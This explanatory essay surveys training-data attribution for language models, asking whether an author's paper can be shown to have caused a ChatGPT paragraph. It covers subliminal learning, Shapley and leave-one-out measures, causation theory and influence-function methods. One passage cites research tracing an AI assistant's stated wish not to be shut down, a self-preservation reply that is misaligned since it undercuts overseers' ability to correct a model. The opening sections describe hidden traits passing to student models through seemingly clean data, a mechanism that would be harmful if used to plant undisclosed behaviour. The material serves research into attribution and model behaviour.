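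In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model acquired a judge model's trait in some set-ups, even though the judge only scored the student's attempts at unrelated writing. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the differences between that judge's scores and those of a judge without the trait.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the best-known evidence for this kind of transfer in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then removed any reference to the trait from the results and trained a student model on what was left. After this training, the student was much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called this effect subliminal learning, and it also occurred when the teacher produced code or written reasoning.

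The trait passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If two models start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions a gradient step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's, on any data, also moves the student's weights in roughly the teacher's direction. The same numbers need not have that effect on a model that started from different weights.

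In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside the models. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that learns to match the numbers learns a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. When the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, students picked up almost none of the preference.

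Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. In their tests, the effect depended on the size of the add-on, usually weakened or disappeared if the student had different standing instructions at test time, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but their model had only 160 million weights.

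Tang and colleagues also found that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. They trained many students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
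| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The original condition is therefore too strict as a rule but a good guide to where the effect is large. The models in the second row began with identical weights and read the same text, but shuffling the order of that text was enough to remove most of the transfer. Some of the stronger results between different models came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability, so ordinary distillation may produce less transfer.

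A student model can pick up more from its teacher than simple preferences, such as a liking for owls. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary function that could not have appeared in any model's training data. They then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's word lists and its answers to unrelated requests, after removing all digits and any words connected with the task. The student's predictions accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. However, this worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. When it trained on the text alone, it learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their content.

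In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that student models sometimes develop a preference that is similar to the teacher's but not the same.

None of these experiments passed on anything as specific as Smith's sequence of ideas. If her idea reached ChatGPT indirectly, it is much more likely to have come through a summary or a set of notes than through a list of numbers. But the experiments show that having a model's entire training corpus wouldn't always be enough to explain what it learned. Someone who read all the training data for the student model that preferred owls would find only numbers, and would have to examine the teacher model to learn where the preference came from.

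## What it means to say that one source caused an output

An investigator with the full training corpus, the exact training code and unlimited computing power could delete Smith's paper, train ChatGPT again and see whether the paragraph changed. She would still have to decide whether that is the right comparison, because other comparisons can give the opposite answer. For Earp and colleagues, Smith's claim to credit depends on her work having played a causal role in the paragraph, so the definition of a causal role matters. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) similarly concludes from recent research on tracing that researchers should decide which quantity they want to estimate before they choose a method.

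### Three measures of a document's effect

Every measure needs a score for the model's behaviour, such as the share of its answers to a certain prompt that contain Smith's idea. Let m(D) be the score of a model trained on the corpus D. The leave-one-out effect of a document d is the difference that removing it would make, and the same definition works for a group of documents G, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out:

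leave-one-out effect of d = m(D) − m(D without d)

group effect of G = m(D) − m(D without G)

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Imagine adding the documents one at a time, training a new model after each addition, and noting how much the score rose when d arrived. The Shapley value of d is its average rise over every possible order:

Shapley value of d = (1 ÷ N!) × the sum, over all orders, of [m(P with d) − m(P)]

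Here N is the number of documents and P is the set of documents that come before d in a given order. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, favour this measure because it is the only one that meets four conditions: a document that never changes the score gets zero, equally useful documents get equal values, the values add up to the total, and values for separate test texts can be added together.

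Suppose an idea appears in ten documents, and a model can learn it from any three of them. The rest of the corpus stays the same. The score is 1 if the model learns the idea and 0 if it doesn't.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove any one document | 0 |
| Remove any seven | 0 |
| Remove any eight | 1 |
| Remove all ten | 1 |
| Shapley value of each document | 1/10 |

The Shapley value is 1/10 because a document raises the score only when it arrives third, which happens in a tenth of the orders.

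None of these numbers looks much like an intellectual debt. The leave-one-out effect gives no credit to any of the ten authors, although the model would not have the idea without them. The group effect is more sensible, but it doesn't give any one author's share, and a group of eight of the papers and a cookbook also has an effect of 1, even though the cookbook contributed nothing. The Shapley value does give each author a share, but each share falls to 1/100 if ninety more authors restate the idea, and a debt to Smith shouldn't shrink because other people repeated her idea.

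Under the Shapley value, people can also gain credit by copying. In *Rethinking Data Value*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that if someone duplicates every dataset in a collection, the duplicates get half the total value. If nine of the ten documents were one person's copies of Smith's paper, that person would get nine-tenths of the value.

It may still be a reasonable starting point for dividing a licence fee among people who supply data. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues argue in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) that the right kind of attribution depends on its purpose. A blanket licence might be enough to pay creators, but a creator who wants a reputation for expertise needs people to know who made the work.

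### Redundancy in real training data

The ten-document example is artificial, but real models can often still learn what a text contains after it is removed from their training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models and collected 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained again from scratch. The new models could still finish about 40 per cent of them. Most of these had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model could continue without having seen the passage. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

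This is a problem for any method that scores documents one at a time and picks those with the highest scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that such a ranking ignores interactions between training examples. In the ten-document case, every leave-one-out score would be zero, so the ranking would not show that the documents mattered together.

An earlier study avoided removing documents one at a time. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections and, for each collection, trained 400 small models on random quarters of it. To measure a document's influence on a test text, they compared the models that had trained on the document with those that hadn't:

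influence of d on a text = average accuracy on the text with d − average accuracy without d

They called a document's influence on the model's prediction of that same document counterfactual memorisation.

In the ten-document example, this measure gives each document about 0.30. A document makes the difference when exactly two of the other nine are in the same random quarter, which happens about 30 per cent of the time. With random halves, the figure would be 0.07. The sample size is a choice about how to run the experiment, so a document's influence depends partly on how someone decided to measure it.

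Among news articles with near-duplicates, those with more duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorisation (a correlation of −0.39). Single documents had almost no influence on most test texts. Where one did have a strong influence, the test text was usually a near-copy of it. For example, one website's report on a book by Pope Benedict XVI raised the model's accuracy on another site's almost identical report by 12 percentage points. The effect was less than 4 points between two differently worded reports of the same turkey recall. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would show strong influence between texts with similar meanings and no shared wording, but they had no suitable data to test this. Smith's case would require that kind of influence.

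### What philosophers say about redundant causes

Philosophers call a case like the ten documents overdetermined, meaning that several causes are present and fewer would have been enough. The usual example is two stones that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on assigning blame among AI agents, notes that "deleting either sufficient cause alone leaves the outcome standing".

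In 1973 David Lewis proposed that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. On this view, neither stone causes the bottle to break. Lewis replied that people have no firm opinion about such cases, so a theory may or may not count each throw as a cause, and that the two throws together may be the cause. He later suggested that one event causes another if altering the first would alter the second, including when and how it happens. Smith's paper would then count as a cause, since different wording in it would have changed the weights slightly. But so would almost every other document in the corpus, including unrelated ones such as recipes.

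The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", comes from legal philosophy, where Richard Wright developed it from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Any three of the ten documents are sufficient, and each of the three is necessary to that set, so all ten are causes. Critics object that the test can also count a back-up that never did anything, like a third stone that arrives after the bottle has broken. Wright replies that the set must have produced the result through a process that ran to completion. That condition is hard to interpret for training. A model might learn the idea from the first three documents it trains on, but their effects fade, and the other seven may be the reason it still has the idea at the end.

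Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition allows the investigator to imagine other changes first. If seven of the papers were missing, removing one more would change the output, so each paper counts as a cause. Halpern and Hana Chockler added a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. Here k is 7, so each paper's degree of responsibility is 1/8. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) notes that Shapley values measure average contributions and don't identify the causes of a particular event.

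A common complaint about Halpern and Pearl's definition is that what counts as a cause depends on what the investigator includes in the causal model. Halpern accepts this and says people have to argue for their choice of model. In Smith's case, the choice of model is the right thing to argue about, because the ten-document example leaves out how the documents came to be written.

### The corpus and the history behind it

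Suppose Smith wrote the first of the ten papers and the other nine authors learned the idea from her. If the developers had left her paper out of the corpus, the model would still have learned the idea from the other nine, so her paper's effect is 0. If she had never written the paper and nobody else had come up with the idea, neither the other nine papers nor the model would contain it, so the effect is 1.

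Only the question about history bears on who originated the idea, and nobody can answer it by measuring the weights. If all ten authors had thought of the idea independently and happened to write exactly the same ten papers, the corpus would be identical, and so would every weight if training also made the same random choices. But Smith's absence would then have made no difference. Any test of the model alone must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

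*AUDITA* simulates a practical version of this problem with two incidents that have identical logs. The second of two commands took effect in one incident, but a lock-out stopped it in the other. Every method that used only the logs gave the same verdict on both incidents, so it was right about one and wrong about the other.

A model may have learned some history from its training data. If the nine later papers cite Smith, the model may be able to identify her as the first. That would be a useful lead, but the evidence is in those papers, and an investigator could check it by reading them.

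Zheng and colleagues use a version of the Shapley value that counts original data before anything derived from it, based on records of what came from what. If one copy is enough to teach the model, the original gets all the value. However, in the ten-document example this method gives Smith nothing. Her paper can't teach the idea alone, so it adds nothing when counted first, and the other nine papers each get 1/9. The method accounts for who copied whom but still measures only what each document adds to the training data.

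*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* covers a case closer to the historical one, in which a system affects the data it will learn from next. Changing one example then also changes later examples, and the paper counts those changes as part of the first example's effect. Scholarship works in much the same way, but nobody can rerun it without Smith to see what would change.

Even a reliable answer about what would have happened if Smith hadn't published wouldn't settle priority. If another scholar would have published the same idea two years later, the model might well have learned it without Smith, but she would still have published it first.

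### When the model would have got there anyway

The model might also have produced the idea by coincidence, without any of the ten papers, which Earp and colleagues call "algorithmic independent convergence".

Convergence can be a matter of degree because a model picks its words partly at random. Suppose ChatGPT gives Smith's sequence of ideas in 3 per cent of its answers to a certain prompt, and a version trained without her paper would do so in 2 per cent. If her paper never made the idea less likely, roughly one in three of the matching paragraphs would not have appeared without it. The writers have only one paragraph, and they cannot tell from it whether it would have appeared anyway.

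Training a model only on text from before an idea existed can test for convergence. This removes the original source and everything derived from it, so it comes closer to answering the question about history than deleting one paper does. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes a model with 13 billion weights that its developers trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. For comparison, they also trained a modern counterpart of the same design. *Introducing talkie* proposes testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

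If a model like this reached Turing's result, that would be good evidence that a model can reach it without Turing. It wouldn't prove that a modern model did so, because a modern model could also have learned the result from other people's accounts of it. The test also requires a corpus with no later information in it. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey*, the talkie model correctly identified Franklin D. Roosevelt as president from 1933 to 1937, although its training data was meant to contain only pre-1930 text.

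### Differences between training runs

So far, m(D) has been a single number. But training twice on the same corpus normally gives two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the documents are random. If the investigator retrains without Smith's paper and the paragraph changes, it might have changed even with the paper included.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how large this problem is for three small models. They retrained each model on many random subsets of its data, several times per subset. They then divided the variance between runs on the same subset by the variance due to changing the subset. The median ratio was 0.39 for GPT-2, a small language model, 0.19 for another language model, and 3.43 for an image classifier, so chance typically caused more than three times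 as much variance in the classifier as changing the data did. These comparisons changed many training examples at once, so the effect of one paper would normally be much harder to detect.

Averaging over many training runs helps, but it takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of just 1,024. This required training one model on the full set and 50 models with one example left out of each, then repeating the process with different random choices until it had been done 50 times, for a total of 2,550 runs.

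An average can also hide differences that matter. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) compare two training examples whose removal raises accuracy by the same average amount. Removing the first always raises it by 0.1 per cent, while removing the second raises it by 1 per cent, but only one time in ten. Removing the first is better for someone who plans to retrain once, and removing the second is better for someone who will train many models and keep the best. Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily one can tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also compared the whole range of outcomes, and found an example whose removal changed the average only modestly but made the results much less predictable.

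Smith's complaint, however, is about the particular model that produced the paragraph, and *MAGIC* (2025) points out that attribution methods usually predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. One way to test a document's effect on a particular model is to repeat the training with the same random choices but without that document. The *LoRIF* researchers did this within each of their 50 sets of runs, but nobody outside OpenAI could do it for ChatGPT.

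### Crediting documents within a single run

Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by tracking influence while the model trains. At each step, their method estimates how much each document in the batch changed the loss on a chosen test text, and it adds up these estimates over the whole run. A document's total is specific to that model, but it isn't a leave-one-out effect. Each step starts from the weights that the real run had reached, so the method doesn't estimate how training would have gone without the document.

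They tested the method on rewritten text, using a small GPT-2 model. They took a document from the training data and had GPT-4 write new texts based on it to varying degrees. They then used the method to rank about 320,000 training texts, including the original, by how much each contributed to predicting each new text. For comparison, they also ranked the texts with an influence function, which estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining, and with a simple search for shared words. The table gives the original's average rank.

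| New text | Wang and colleagues' method | Influence function | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

Wang and colleagues describe the last kind of text as a complete rewrite and argue that the original's high rank supports paying the owners of training data even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. But in the example they print, the original is a Wikipedia article about a band recruiting new musicians, and the new text is a short story about a classical violinist who tries jazz. The two share a topic but no distinctive idea. The rank of 142 shows that text about musicians helps a model predict other text about musicians. That is a much weaker claim than saying the story came from the article.

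The heavy paraphrase is closer to Smith's case, and we know its source because GPT-4 wrote it from the original. Yet about thirty other documents ranked above the original as contributors. The ranking isn't necessarily wrong, since those documents may have done more to help the small model predict the paraphrase. But anyone who treated the top-ranked document as the source would have credited the wrong author, and a simple search for shared words would have come much closer to finding the original.

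## Estimating a document's influence from gradients

Retraining ChatGPT without Smith's paper would be enormously expensive and would measure the influence of only that paper. Researchers therefore try to estimate the leave-one-out effect from the finished model. Their main tool is the influence function, which belongs to a family of statistical methods used since the 1970s to find out how much a fitted model depends on a single data point. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning, and most later methods are attempts to make that paper's formula work on larger models.

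### The formula, term by term

Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest possible average loss over n documents. The average slope for every weight is then zero, because the documents that would raise the weight exactly balance those that would lower it. Now suppose we make Smith's paper count slightly more by adding ε times its loss to the average, where ε is a tiny number. If g is the list of slopes for her paper, this adds ε × g to the average slopes, and the weights shift until the slopes from the rest of the corpus cancel it.

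How far they shift depends on the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the slopes themselves change as the weights move. Where the curvature is high, a short move is enough to restore the balance. The Hessian, written H, is a table of these rates with one row and one column for every weight. A shift of Δ changes the average slopes by H × Δ, so the balance returns when H × Δ = −ε × g. Solving for the shift gives:

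Δ = −ε × H⁻¹ × g

Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, is equivalent to dividing by the curvature. Each document makes up 1/n of the average, so deleting Smith's paper means setting ε to −1/n.

To get from the weights to the ChatGPT paragraph, take the paragraph's own list of slopes, q, multiply each slope by the shift in the corresponding weight, and add up the results:

estimated change in the paragraph's loss = (1/n) × q · (H⁻¹ × g)

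A positive result means the paragraph would have been less probable without Smith's paper. The paper scores highly if training on it would change the same weights in the same direction as training on the paragraph, especially if those changes would barely worsen the model's predictions on the rest of the corpus. Documents that the model still predicts badly also tend to score highly, because their gradients are larger.

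The formula is easy to check on a model that fits a single weight to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, where the loss for each value is half its squared distance from the weight. The best fit is the mean, 4. The slope of each value's loss is the weight minus the value, which for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature is 1. For deleting the 10, the formula therefore gives an estimated change in the weight of (1/4) × (−6) = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

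The estimate is too small because it ignores the 10's contribution to the curvature. Deleting the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, and dividing 1.5 by 0.75 to account for this gives the right answer, 2. Koh and Liang include this correction at an intermediate step of their derivation, then drop it because it vanishes as ε approaches zero. With n values, the estimate is too small by a fraction 1/n, so with a thousand values the error would be only 0.1 per cent.

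The error is worse for groups. Adding the separate estimates for the 3 and the 10 gives a change of −1.25, but deleting both moves the mean from 4 to 1.5, a change of −2.5. Basu, You and Feizi proposed a correction in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) and showed that it helps with linear models. The problem can persist even in a large corpus. If Smith's paper and nine restatements of it are almost the only texts on her subject, they may supply most of the resistance in the directions that matter for her idea, even if they are a tiny share of the corpus.

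The formula works well on simple models. Koh and Liang tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,840 weights, and its estimates closely matched what happened when they deleted examples and retrained. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was still 0.86. In another test, they altered hospital records so that they included only four young children, three of whom had been readmitted soon after leaving. The resulting model made mistakes about other children. When they used the formula to find which of roughly 20,000 patients had caused one such mistake, those four scored 30 to 40 times higher than anyone else.

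### What breaks in a large network

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl. But a neural network's loss is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. Because the formula divides by the curvature, it gives no answer in the flat directions, where the curvature is zero, and its result can have the wrong sign in the directions that curve downwards.

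The formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop well before that, which can make its estimate inaccurate. In the example of the mean, if the fit starts at 0 and takes one training step that adds an eighth of the distance to each value, it moves to (1 + 2 + 3 + 10) ÷ 8 = 2. Without the 10, the same step would have moved it to 0.75, so the 10 made a difference of 1.25. Applied at 2, the formula gives a difference of (10 − 2) ÷ 4 = 2, which is 60 per cent too high.

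Finally, the Hessian of a large model is far too big to use. For Llama 3.1 405B it would have about 1.6 × 10²³ entries, and the formula needs its inverse.

The usual repair for the first two problems is to replace the Hessian with a related table that has no downward curvature, and to add a small constant, called damping, so that no direction is flat. This makes the formula usable but changes what it measures. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that earlier researchers, including Basu, Pope and Feizi in 2021, had found that influence functions match retraining poorly in neural networks. They also describe a 2022 analysis by Juhan Bae and others that split the mismatch into five sources of error. The three largest came from non-unique solutions and unfinished training.

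Bae's group concluded that the repaired formula estimates how much the probability of the paragraph would change if we adjusted the finished model to predict Smith's paper slightly better or worse, with a penalty for changing its weights or its outputs on the rest of the training data. That is worth knowing, but it differs from the leave-one-out effect. If Smith's paper had helped to change the course of training early on, this measure would probably miss it. Grosse and colleagues checked their own method against Bae's measure but left open how well that measure captures what happens in training.

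To deal with the size of the Hessian, they used an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers of the network. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals are independent of the slopes at the output, so it can replace one huge table with the product of two smaller ones. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, and its exact table would have 10¹⁶ entries. The two smaller tables have 200 million in total. EK-FAC then finds the main directions of curvature and remeasures the curvature along each one, which corrects some of the error.

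TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues published in 2023, instead combines each document's slopes at random into a much shorter list. The shorter lists roughly preserve how similar any two documents' original lists were, and the matching curvature table is small enough to invert. TRAK can also average its results over several trained models, which makes them more reliable but takes more computation.

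### Following the training run backwards

EK-FAC and TRAK both estimate a document's influence from the finished weights. Unrolled differentiation instead follows the training run itself. In the one-step example, it would multiply the 10 by its factor of one-eighth in the update, giving the correct difference of 1.25. Over a long run, it also has to carry each update's effect through all the later ones. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues published in 2024, approximates that calculation.

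*MAGIC* does it exactly. It starts from the paragraph's slopes for the final weights and works back through the run one update at a time. At each update, it calculates how the paragraph's loss would have changed if each document in that batch had counted slightly more, then calculates the paragraph's slopes for the weights before the update. Each training document's score is the sum of its results over the whole run. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for robots, explains that a naive version would save a copy of the model after every update. The algorithm MAGIC uses needs far fewer saved copies but some extra computation.

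MAGIC's scores are exact only for very small changes in how much a document counts, so using them to predict the effect of deleting a document means extrapolating, as in the example of the mean. The method also needs a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard processes often don't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the documents used in those steps.

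### Comparing the estimates with real retraining

Researchers usually judge these methods by the linear datamodelling score. They remove a random part of the training data, often 1 per cent, retrain the model, and record its loss on a test text. They repeat this with many random removals. The method under test predicts each loss by adding up its scores for the missing documents. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. It is 1 if the method puts the retrained models in exactly the right order, and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

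*MAGIC* reports a score of 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for the better of TRAK and EK-FAC. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, fine-tuned on example instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other two did no better than chance. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.995 for a language model with 92 million weights and 0.91 for an image classifier. The classifier's score fell to 0.78 when the researchers removed 5 per cent of the data.

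These results apply to a single training run with every random choice held fixed. Each retrained model started from the same weights as the original and saw the remaining data in the same order, so a high score doesn't show that the method could predict a run with new random choices. For Vary and colleagues' image classifier, where chance mattered far more than the data, even a perfect prediction of the average result could not have a correlation above about 0.48 with individual new runs. Holding these choices fixed also makes the comparison somewhat unfair to TRAK and EK-FAC, which don't try to reproduce the effects of chance in a particular run.

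A fixed run is arguably the right setting for Smith's complaint, but a good score is little evidence that a method is right about any one document. If each test removes a random 1 per cent of the data, Smith's paper would be missing from only about three of 300 retrained models, so a method could be badly wrong about her paper and still score well. Random removals would also almost never take out all ten papers containing her idea, the deletion that would make a difference. In both language-model tests, the researchers traced influence only from a short fine-tuning stage. The 92-million-weight model had 2,048 training examples in that stage, and the researchers did not try to trace what it had learned in pretraining.

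The other difficulty is cost. MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for every text it explains, and each pass costs three to five times as much as the training. Chen and colleagues reduced this by measuring combinations of texts and working out the individual scores from the combinations. For 500 test texts, their method SPELL gave these results on the small language model:

| Backward passes | Linear datamodelling score, 1% of data removed |
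|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.39 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.995 |

A tenfold saving therefore costs most of the accuracy, and it is no help to someone with only one paragraph to explain.

### What researchers found in large models

The best-known studies of large models predate 2025 and use approximations like EK-FAC. Grosse and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, studied language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's reply that it didn't want to be shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages, including one about Anglican bishops in colonial America, shared only short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay,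 and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. These two passages shared few words with the reply but had a similar theme.

The researchers saw the same trend in programming, mathematics and text in other languages. The larger the model, the more abstract the connection between its output and the passages that influenced it. This is encouraging for Smith, since the paragraph contains her ideas but not her words. However, the researchers found that influence was spread over many passages. They also searched only part of the training corpus, so they may have missed more influential passages.

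The researchers also found that a training passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the response. When they reversed the order, the influence fell to almost nothing. So if Smith stated her conclusion first and then argued for it, while the ChatGPT paragraph built up to the same conclusion, her paper might get a very low score.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models answer mathematical questions by recalling the answers. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, using a sample of 5 million pretraining documents containing 2.5 billion tokens. They used EK-FAC to rank the documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such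 as finding the slope of a line through two points. Then they looked for the answers in the top 500 documents for each question.

| | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Line-slope questions with a general method in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

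The sample contained the answers to many of the mathematical steps, but the documents with those answers ranked lower in influence. Documents that influenced one mathematical question tended to influence others of the same type, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned general procedures from many examples rather than looking up answers. If that is right, it is harder to credit one source for a model's use of a method than for its use of a fact.

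The researchers had some evidence that the rankings reflected real causes. In a separate fine-tuning test, removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retraining reduced a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. But the main study covered only a sample of the corpus, and the researchers admit that it may have missed rare, highly influential documents. They think this is unlikely for simple arithmetic, but it is much more likely for an obscure scholarly argument. The rankings also contained some noise, and the top document for one mathematical question was unrelated to the question.

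In late 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues introduced TrackStar, which combines compressed gradients with a simplified measure of curvature. They applied it to a model with 8 billion weights and searched its full training corpus of about 160 billion tokens rather than a sample. TrackStar was better than earlier methods at finding passages that affected the model's answers. But it was worse at finding passages that stated the fact in question than BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by the words they share with a query.

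A passage that states a fact needn't be the one that most influences the model's answer, so this result isn't necessarily a failure of TrackStar. If thousands of pages say that Paris is the capital of France, any one of them adds very little, while a page about French cities in general might make the answer more likely. The distinction is awkward for anyone who wants to cite a source, because readers would expect a reference to the passage that states the fact.

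### Newer tests

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked more directly whether influential documents contain what the model learned. They trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences from which they could have learned a particular fact or point of grammar. If the second model then got it wrong, the removed sentences must have mattered, and a good method should rank them highly.

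The results for grammar were mixed but often good. The share of the top ten sentences that contained the relevant construction ranged from about 30 to 86 per cent. Many of the other sentences were related to the construction. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself".

Facts were much harder to trace. Removing the relevant sentences from a Wikipedia corpus lowered the model's accuracy on 3,221 facts by only 3.2 percentage points, and the full model knew only 261 facts that the model trained without those sentences didn't. For those 261, the researchers used K-FAC, the simpler form of EK-FAC, to find the ten most influential sentences. Only 19 per cent of the sentences it found mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66 per cent mentioned just one. About a fifth were fragments without a finite verb, like "Buenos Aires,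 October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to a standard adjustment that gives every sentence's gradient the same length, so that a single name in a very short sentence counts for a lot. They trained each model only once, and a search for pairs of names can miss facts expressed in other ways.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on made-up rules and functions, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each one. When one document taught each function, TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time and EK-FAC about 70 per cent. When 50 differently worded documents taught each function, TRAK found fewer than 10 per cent of them and EK-FAC about 45 per cent. Most other gradient methods, including SOURCE and TrackStar, did poorly throughout.

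One would expect some decline with so much redundancy, but Yu and colleagues also found a more mundane cause. With the standard loss, a token's gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in it, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token. At a probability of 0.99, only 1 per cent of the signal remains. The words that state a fact can therefore contribute almost nothing to the document's gradient once the model has learned them well, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further.

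They fixed this by using a different loss that lacks the 1 − p factor, and by scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting, a basic gradient method then found 100 per cent of the correct documents, up from 1 per cent. The change of loss also helped on an older benchmark of real facts, where the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. With the largest removal, accuracy fell by 40 per cent when TRAK used the new loss, compared with 8 per cent before. This is a good reply to some of the criticism of influence functions, because it shows that part of the trouble was the choice of loss, which can be fixed. It doesn't show how well the methods would work on a paragraph of argument, because every test answer was a single token and the models learned the invented facts in fine-tuning.

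Zhe Li and colleagues raised a broader objection in 2024, reporting that influence functions performed poorly on most of the language-model tasks they tried. They argued that changes in a model's weights don't reliably indicate changes in its behaviour, and they got better results by comparing the model's internal activity on different texts. But results in this field depend heavily on the benchmark, and the same method did badly in all of Yu and colleagues' tests.

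At ETH Zurich, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reversed the calculation in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They trained two copies of a model on a text it had written, for ten steps each, one to make the text more probable and the other to make it less probable. They then looked for the training documents whose loss differed most between the two copies. If training on a document strongly affected the model's loss on the text, training on the text should strongly affect its loss on the document. This holds exactly in the influence formula, which gives the same number when the document and the text are swapped. The method also takes less computation because it needs only each document's loss, not its gradient.

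To compare methods, the researchers trained the original model for one more step on the documents each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the text changed in either direction. The table shows the average percentage change for the top ten documents.

| Method | Wikipedia model | Literary model |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional method | 78 | 355 |
| BM25 | 57 | 103 |
| TrackStar (simplified) | 9 | 56 |
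| Random documents | 9 | 50 |

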